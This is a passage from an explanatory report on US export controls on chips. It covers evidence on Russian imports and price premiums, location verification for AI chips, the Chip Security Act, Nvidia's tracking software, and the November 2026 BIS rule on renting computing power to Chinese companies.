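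Much of the disagreement probably comes from the records each study used. The KSE trackers rely on what Russia's trading partners report, and the partners have reasons to hide sales that could bring sanctions on them. The UAE publishes no product-level trade data, yet an earlier KSE investigation traced about 5% of the goods to it in 2023. Emlinger and Lefebvre used a database that includes Russia's own import declarations through June 2024. Risinger and colleagues concede that their method undercounts and that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the shortfall. The KSE Institute's tracker for the third quarter of 2026 is headlined "Official Trade Data May Understate Russia's Imports of War-Critical Goods".

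The higher estimates are therefore more believable for 2023. No equally good source covers 2025 and 2026, so claims that Russian imports have since fallen or recovered rest on weaker evidence. Even if the higher estimates are right, the controls may still have limited supply, because Russia was expanding weapons production and would presumably have bought much more without them.

### What Russian buyers pay

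A price premium measures how much more Russia pays than someone else for the same kind of goods:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ comparison price) − 1.

A premium of 300% means that Russia pays four times the comparison price. The answer depends heavily on the comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What China charges Russia and its other customers for priority goods, 2025 | About 300% more |
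| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers and the world price, most of the war | Under 50% more |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority goods from countries without sanctions, before the war and up to June 2024 | Up 122% |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia, before and after sanctions | Up about 70% |

The two KSE figures can both be right because China sells many goods below the world price. Suppose China charges other customers $10 for a component that costs $30 on the world market. If Russia pays China $40, it pays 300% more than China's other customers but 33% more than the world price.

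Russia also paid China a premium before the war, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. If that premium had been 80%, a rise to 300% would mean relative prices rose by 122% (4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.2), which happens to match Emlinger and Lefebvre's result. Customs codes don't distinguish a higher markup from a better product. Risinger and Hilgenstock also stress that their results depend on choices such as how to treat extreme prices, and they found that the overall premium appeared to have declined recently.

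Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to sellers' fatter margins. In their figures for priority goods from countries without sanctions, the increase appears more evenly split between the price at export, which rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the price Russia recorded on arrival to the price at export, which rose by 53%. Together these account for the 122% increase in the price on arrival (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). The ratio covers freight and insurance, and may also include markups by traders who resold the goods along the way.

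Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price of EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by only about 3%, while the price of those countries' exports to Russia rose by about 70%. A European distributor looking for customers who overpay would have missed most of the trade, because the markup came after its own sale.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that customer checks help. Buyers of some goods usually rely on letters of credit, in which banks in both countries guarantee payment and check the customer. Exports to the three countries grew much less for sanctioned goods that depend on these letters. These goods may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that bank checks discourage diversion or push it toward goods that need no bank guarantee.

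Together, the price and route studies suggest that the controls made Russia wait several months for new suppliers, pay more and accept some worse products, but did not cut off its supply.

### Where trade data mislead

Trade statistics arrive late, and some countries stop reporting them. When the first KSE tracker came out in April 2026, Kazakhstan's latest figures dated from early 2024 and Vietnam's from December 2023. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which the think tank still updates, reconstructs Russian trade using data from 38 countries that accounted for about 80% of it.

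Six-digit codes are also broad. The one for processors and controllers covers the chips in both washing machines and missiles. Exporters can also misdeclare goods under a neighboring code, for instance by declaring a non-medical X-ray machine as a dental one, which EU sanctions don't cover. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for this by tracking unsanctioned products closely related to sanctioned ones. Exports of these to the three countries also rose, but the researchers concluded that misdeclaration had not played an important part overall.

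Diversion is hardest to detect in large trading hubs. If a hub imports $2 billion of chips a month and passes $20 million of them to Russia, the diverted chips are 1% of the total, and ordinary monthly changes would hide them. For this reason, Risinger and Hilgenstock say they can't attribute growth in shipments to Hong Kong, the UAE or Turkey to evasion. Sudden growth and mirror gaps are most useful as signs of diversion in small economies like Kyrgyzstan, but most of Russia's chips appear to come through large ones.

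### How the findings reach sellers

Since March 2024, BIS has sent some companies supplier-list letters. Each names foreign firms that, according to commercial trade data, have been sending priority-list goods to Russia. The company receiving the letter may never have dealt with any of them. BIS expects it to look closely for red flags in sales to the named firms and resolve any it finds, but the letter does not ban those sales.

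BIS uses the more specific red-flag letter to tell a company that one of its own customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item that customer bought before. BIS treats the letter as notice of a high probability of a violation, which is close to the legal definition of knowledge. The seller then needs positive information that the customer has stopped, and should keep a record of how it reached that decision. Shipping without resolving the warning is an aggravating factor in any penalty. Such letters weaken the financial incentive not to ask questions, because the seller can no longer say it had no reason to ask.

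A letter helps only the company that receives it. BIS recommends that other companies check buyers of priority goods against a free website run by the Trade Integrity Project, part of the British-based Open-Source Centre. The site lists companies that have shipped such goods to Russia since 2023, according to public trade data.

A trader named in a letter or on the website can register a new company. If the new company uses the same office, an address entry on the Entity List can still cover it, along with any honest tenants there.

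According to the audit of Russia-related checks, BIS specialists chose which recipients to inspect without recording their reasons. Trade data could also help them choose, but a trader that opened last month at a new address will not appear in the data until a customs office has recorded its shipments and someone has obtained the records.

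## Tracking the goods themselves

A trader can register under a new name in days, but the server it sold keeps the same serial number. Some monitoring therefore tracks the item and doesn't rely on what the customer says. It uses repair records, locks on machine tools and, for AI chips, the time a chip takes to reply to a message.

### Serial numbers, repairs and returns

A serial number ties one unit to one sale. If a maker sells a server to a company in Malaysia and later receives a warranty claim for it from Shenzhen, the maker knows that the server moved and which buyer to ask about it. Collecting this evidence takes almost no effort, since the owner has to give the serial number to get a free repair.

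The owner of a smuggled chip can do without the warranty, and chips seldom break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 2,000 diverted chips would produce about nine failures a year, and the owner could have an independent repairer handle them all. Warranty records are probably most useful for finding diverted chips whose buyers didn't know their history.

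Labels are also easy to fake. The replicas in the alleged Super Micro scheme carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only compared stickers with a list could have found a match. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and confirming a chip's identity from the cryptographic key inside it. The inspector also needs a correct list, but BIS's license and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, and its general recordkeeping rules don't require a current inventory.

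The same paper proposes random returns as a cheaper alternative to visits. BIS would have to build and maintain a registry of chips and their owners, then pick serial numbers at random. Each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check it and send it back. By the same formula used for inspections, if a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, ten requests would find a missing one 65% of the time, and 30 requests 96% of the time. The deadline matters a great deal because a diverted chip could be flown back for the check, and Hong Kong is only about four hours from Kuala Lumpur by air. Embassy staff would also have to learn to spot replicas and swapped identifiers.

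None of this works for the 200 converter chips, which have no serial numbers.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Some makers of precision machine tools, including the Japanese company DMG Mori, fit their machines with a device that detects relocation. If the owner moves the machine, its controls stop working until the maker or a dealer unlocks them. The maker can then ask where the machine is now and who will use it.

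A lock that detects movement suits goods that weigh several tons and need an engineer to install them, because the maker's staff have usually seen the first site. A distributor of small electronic parts has no known first site to start from. The lock detects only movement, so it can't stop a factory from making missile parts with a machine that stays where it was installed. Older machines may lack the device, and a skilled technician might bypass it. Russia now mostly buys Chinese machines, which locks on Japanese or German ones don't affect.

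### How a reply time limits distance

An AI chip in a data center is normally connected to a network, so a maker or regulator can check it remotely. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals often can't penetrate a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and researchers have faked the signals with about $200 of equipment.

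Delay-based checking uses trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light,

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

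A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way. In that time, light travels 1,500 km in a vacuum and about 1,000 km in optical fiber, where it is about a third slower.

A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little about its location, because internet traffic often takes detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds from Seoul to Shanghai and 349 milliseconds from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

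For this reason, the simplest version of the check tests only whether a chip can reply fast enough to rule out a forbidden country, without pinpointing its location. Officials investigate any chip that fails. An owner who deliberately slows the replies only makes the chip look more suspicious.

IAPS illustrates the check with measured delays between real data centers. In its example, a Japanese company has bought a chip for use in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka.

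| Where the chip really is | Actual distance from Osaka | Round trip | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at full light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the signal travels at fiber speed, the timing of the reply from Tokyo narrowly rules out China. If it could travel at full light speed, as over a radio or laser link, the possible range just reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner fails the check. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this.

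Ruling out mainland China is easier in Southeast Asia, where many of the alleged smuggling schemes ran. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, even if the signal travels at full light speed. A chip in Taiwan would have to reply within about a millisecond to rule out the mainland, because Taiwan is so close to the Chinese coast.

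### Keys, landmarks and regular contact

The method depends on the chip's secret key. If someone extracted it, a computer in a permitted country could reply in the chip's place. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds that most AI chips can't run the exchange alone. The server's main processor has to pass the messages along, without being able to copy the key.

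*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) examines whether a chip can be identified by tiny physical differences instead of a stored key. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, fingerprints from the same chip generally resembled each other and differed from those of other chips, though one chip's readings occasionally varied widely. The sample is small, since a working system would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

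IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks, costing under $1 million over several years, would cover the world well enough to detect smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published, estimate up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher estimate is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size.

The chip must also be switched on, connected and allowed through its owner's firewall. The check can't locate a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse, so it would have missed the H200s that were reportedly piling up in Hong Kong in November. Smugglers can also leave a chip disconnected from the landmarks. A missing reply then has to count as a warning sign, which works only if someone knows which chips should be replying and from where.

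### What tests have found

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether network round-trip times could locate a rented machine. The test ruled out nine of 11 decoy data center sites and accepted the true one. One of the 169 measuring stations that replied gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. A real system would have to verify the measuring stations as well as the chips.

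Location estimates are more accurate where landmarks are dense. The unsigned design note cites a European study that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. That is precise enough for most export controls, which usually depend on the country.

The results are more discouraging when researchers assume an adversary. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which attackers shifted a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 km by selectively delaying replies, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimate by about 700 km. These attacks work against systems that estimate a position from several landmarks. Delaying replies doesn't help an attacker pass the simpler test of whether a chip is close to one trusted server.

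Private fiber lines also threaten the simpler test. They avoid the detours of the public internet, so a distant chip can reply unusually fast. The design note suggests basing limits on typical internet delays, set so that about 95% of past measurements satisfied them, but a distant chip on a private line could still pass. A limit based on the speed of light in fiber prevents this because it already allows for the fastest possible line. However, IAPS found in informal trials that, at full light speed, chips in permitted places might fail to prove they are there more than half the time.

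Results like these support using the check to decide whom to investigate, and argue against punishing anyone on a single reading.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The definition of that term, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

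The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department decide whether to use delay-based checks at all. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House committee's version does not require companies to add tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some existing business practices and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

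Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged staging of replica servers makes that a reasonable worry.

As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

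The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act on chipmaking tools. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed it in May and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could reveal diversions that location checks would miss, since an employee may know about a warehouse of chips that nobody has plugged in.

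### Nvidia's own software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the report.

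Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software and said its chips had no hardware tracking technology. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

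The software has two parts. A small program on each server reports the chips' condition but can't change their settings. A daily integrity check uses keys inside the chips to confirm that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Nvidia offers the integrity check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s, the models in the Hao Global case, can run only the monitoring program, so their reports are easier to fake.

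The requirement also applies to only one kind of customer. It would not cover a front company posing as a manufacturer or research lab, and many buyers get their chips from server makers rather than Nvidia. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

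### Security, cost and trust

Nvidia has objected to more intrusive measures mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against a remote shutdown but a much weaker one against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a short message.

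Some proponents want to combine location checks with enforcement. IAPS suggests that regulators could eventually slow down or disable chips whose location they can't verify, and *5G CATS* (2026) proposes building enforcement into the chip and the mobile network because ping-based checks only produce a report. With the error rates seen so far, automatic shutdown would be a bad idea. If 1% of a million honestly used chips failed a check, 10,000 of them would stop working.

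Foreign customers may care more about trust than about the price of the software. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and other governments may dislike an American company knowing where their computing power is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a future chip that would partly address this concern by measuring its own distance from a landmark and reporting only that it is in a permitted area.

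Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, said that honest buyers there already faced a new layer of compliance, but that he would still adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helped them get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Proponents hope that if buyers accept tracking, governments will ease broader restrictions on their countries. So far the US has offered no such relief for using the software.

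Even a perfect location check doesn't cover adversaries who use cloud-based chips in permitted countries, as the unsigned design note acknowledges. A chip in Singapore can reply to a Singapore landmark within a millisecond while a company on the Entity List uses it remotely from Shenzhen.

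## Customer duties for rented computing power

A company that rents AI chips uses them over the internet in someone else's data center. It uploads data and downloads results, such as a trained model. Because no goods cross a border to reach it, no exporter looks up its country on the Country Chart, and no customs office records a shipment that an investigator could find later. Until November 2026, a company in Shenzhen that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia without breaking American law.

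### Why renting fell outside the controls

The EAR control goods, software and technology. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS likewise allowed foreigners to run a controlled program on an American server if they could not download it or obtain its code.

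This reasoning suits most goods, which are useful only to someone who has them. But a chip is valuable for its output, which can be sent over a cable, so someone who rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months gets the same calculations from them as an owner would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to covering rentals in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule required a license for chips bound for a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review points out that it did not expressly state whether renting computing power to such an entity counted. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review attributes much of the growth in their imports to data centers that served Chinese customers, and some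 of it probably to diversion.

### Earlier plans for cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending banking's know-your-customer duty to cloud companies. The companies would verify the identity of customers who rented more than a set amount of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Officials and industry would adjust this threshold over time so that it covered developers of the most capable models and few others. Egan and Heim argued that controls on rentals can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time, while a seller can do neither after shipping a chip.

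The US government never adopted the scheme as written, but the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the plan appears to have stalled at that point.

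In its last week, the Biden administration published a far larger plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required a license for advanced chips everywhere, then relaxed the requirement by country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. A group of close allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had national caps. Each buyer could still import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

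An expanded validated end-user program would let data centers avoid the caps by passing a government review in advance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two versions. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorization to build around the world, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in that group of countries. A company from elsewhere could get permission to build in named places up to a set size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that the second version allowed a company more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its whole country.

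BIS divided the program in two partly because several companies may share one data center. Different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the network security, and use the computing power. A chip seller that knows its customer may therefore know only the company that owns the hardware.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and on November 19, 2026, it formally removed most of the rule, including the country tiers, the data center program and a control on model weights. In the interim, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts, but no rule expressly covered those data centers' rental customers. The main exception was that licensed H200 buyers in China had to screen their own remote users, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.

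### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

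The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data center that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, listed in the EAR as Country Group D:5, number about two dozen and include China, Russia and Iran.

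The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not on where its staff log in. It covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Swiss company's research office in Shanghai, although shipping the chips themselves to Shanghai would require a license for other reasons.

No license exceptions apply to rentals, and BIS reviews rental applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for direct sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company with no realistic chance of buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have a Malaysian data center apply to rent them to it.

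The duty also continues after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs its own license. Whoever owns or runs the data center at that point must get the license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the rules, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

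### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips that reaches the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

Access to 758 or more H100s crosses the threshold. The National Law Review calculated the equivalents for other hardware.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
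| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A set of 758 H100s fills 95 eight-chip servers. At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size that BIS told exporters to watch for in 2025.

To see what a renter could do with 757 chips, divide the H100's TPP by 16, the length in bits of the numbers it uses in this calculation. The chip can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second at its peak. Training runs reach only part of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and 35% is a plausible figure. Ninety days have 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

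757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The same number of hours on 757 H100s would take about five months. V3 was among the best open models of its time, so a renter below the threshold could build a model that was strong by 2024 standards. Training a frontier model this way would take far too long. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which 757 H100s would need about 12 years to perform.

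The threshold is based on the number of chips, regardless of how long they are rented. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day crosses it, while one that rents 757 for a year does not, despite getting about 28 times as much computing. BIS may have chosen to count chips because a supplier can estimate the number before delivery, when nobody knows how long each customer will stay.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let one buyer import each year. But that rule limited a buyer's imports whoever its customers were, while the new threshold excludes everything a data center rents to companies from other countries. An operator in Japan can therefore buy 100,000 chips for Japanese and European customers without coming near the threshold.

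Law firms describe the count slightly differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that all the covered companies receive at a site, while Katten advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group. The difference matters for a data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. Their combined 1,000 chips exceed the threshold, but no single company comes close to it. An operator would be wise to count all the companies' chips together until BIS clarifies the point, which it could do after the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

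### Linked sites and indirect customers

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link between them is only digital. A cloud company therefore can't stay under the threshold by serving one Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta if the two sites are linked in this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

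The rule also covers computing power that reaches a covered company indirectly. A license can be required when the data center's customer is, say, a Singaporean start-up that trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to it. Holland & Knight warns that this requires much more inquiry into customers. Someone who rents out chips would ordinarily ask who is renting them and perhaps why, but seldom who will use the finished model.

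Providing models is the hardest of these to apply. Thousands of software companies sell access to AI models that they run on rented chips, and many have at least one Chinese customer. If one Chinese customer were enough, a large share of ordinary cloud business could count toward the threshold. BIS presumably had in mind companies that develop a model largely for a Chinese client, but a cautious supplier can't rely on that assumption.

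### Evidence of the data center's own checks

In an ordinary sale, a seller that sees no red flag may rely on what its customer says. But under a note to the new rule, a supplier to a foreign data center can show that it lacked knowledge only if it collects information about the data center's own customer checks and can give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in China or the other covered countries. BIS wants to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

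If a data center refuses to supply this information or cannot, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This removes much of the advantage of not asking, because BIS expects the supplier to have a file, and a supplier that never asks a data center about its renters has nothing to show.

The license test depends on a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent, but the customer checks must also cover control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that Chinese owners control. Holland & Knight reads the note as appearing to broaden the idea of an ultimate parent in that direction. Suppose a cloud customer headquartered in Singapore has a Chinese investor that owns 40% of its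 shares and can appoint its chief executive. Whether that investor counts as the customer's ultimate parent is open to argument. The suspended affiliates rule, with its 50% threshold, would not have covered the customer automatically.

Most of what the supplier learns still comes from the data center, which earns money from its renters and may not want to look hard at them. Even an honest data center can be mistaken about a renter. A Chinese company could hide by renting through a reseller or a newly formed company elsewhere, without having to stage a warehouse or relabel a box. Katten lists opaque resellers or brokers, large dedicated clusters, and affiliates under Chinese control among the arrangements that should worry an operator.

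In other ways, a data center is better placed to check a customer than a distributor of converter chips. The relationship lasts as long as the rental, so the operator can see who pays each month, where logins come from and whether use suddenly grows. It can also suspend a customer within minutes, as Egan and Heim pointed out. It has far fewer customers to scrutinize, since only a handful will rent hundreds of advanced chips at once, and its staff can investigate each one by hand.

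Katten recommends that operators ask customers what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and use by covered companies, and that let operators audit and suspend customers. It gives similar advice to banks that lend to data centers, since a borrower that loses its supply of chips may not repay. Lenders could be strict enforcers because they can demand documents before releasing money.

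### Existing customers and recommender systems

A data center that was already renting computing power above the threshold to covered companies when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions".

The penalty is less direct than it sounds because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. The chips are already in place and their use has not changed, so it is hard to find an export or transfer that the operator would need permission for. BIS's leverage is mainly over the operator's future chip orders. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would hurt a data center that expects to replace its chips every few years more than one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

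BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, which it reasons do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest content, not systems that generate text, images, video or software. The supplier must file a report with BIS naming the customer, the computing power and the checks it carried out.

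The "exclusively" condition in this exception will be hard to verify. A chip that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night. The building's operator may see only that its customer is using a lot of power, and the supplier sees even less. The report to BIS will at least record a name and a quantity, and officials could compare that quantity with how much computing a recommender of that size should need.

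Katten found that the rule contradicts itself on these systems. The regulation exempts them from the license requirement, but under the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. BIS's summary supports the exemption, and the wording of a regulation normally counts for more than its preamble. Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

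### Licenses for five countries

Besides the test for data centers, the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and most of the declared buyers in the alleged server-smuggling cases were in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS reviews these applications case by case too, considering each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The old terms still applied to shipments already in transit when the rule appeared if they arrived within 30 days.

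Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license. Their suppliers must instead send BIS monthly reports that include each transaction's parties and their parents, destination, product, TPP and quantity, according to the National Law Review. The exemption does not cover rentals. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to put them in a data center that it knows will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

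A smuggler can get around a list of five countries by using a sixth, but BIS can add countries quickly. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a downgrade in their export-control status. The requirement gives BIS an application that names the recipient before the servers leave, which it lacked in the earlier cases. It is not yet clear whether its reviewers will look harder at new companies in Kuala Lumpur than they did at New Matrix in Beijing.

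The United Arab Emirates' position is less clear. Holland & Knight lists it as a sixth destination that needs a license, with an exception for transactions between preapproved parties. BIS's summary of the rule and the other law firms name only five countries.

The most likely explanation is that the UAE already had its own arrangement. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the country's government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld 2026, Reuters). The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. A reseller in Dubai that isn't on the approved list should expect to need a license under either description. The rule on rentals applies to data centers in the UAE as it does elsewhere abroad, so approval to receive chips doesn't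 include permission to rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies.

### A new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret the phrase "for an entity" in its October 2023 rule. Under this reading, the rule already required a license if a covered company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS said the rule "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the covered company itself received the chips. It told companies that had violated the rule under this reading to report themselves.

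The two tests cover different data centers because one measures an amount and the other a share. The following table lists hypothetical sites, each of which rents H100s to one Chinese company.

| Chips at the foreign site | Rented to the Chinese company | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | Above 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No (0.9 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes (14.2 million) | Yes (90%) |
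| 1,500 | 700 | No (11.1 million) | No (47%) |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Yes (63.3 million) | No (40%) |

The 50% test has no minimum size, so it covers even the tiny site in the first row. It is easy to avoid by building a larger data center, as the last row shows, but the new threshold closes that gap.

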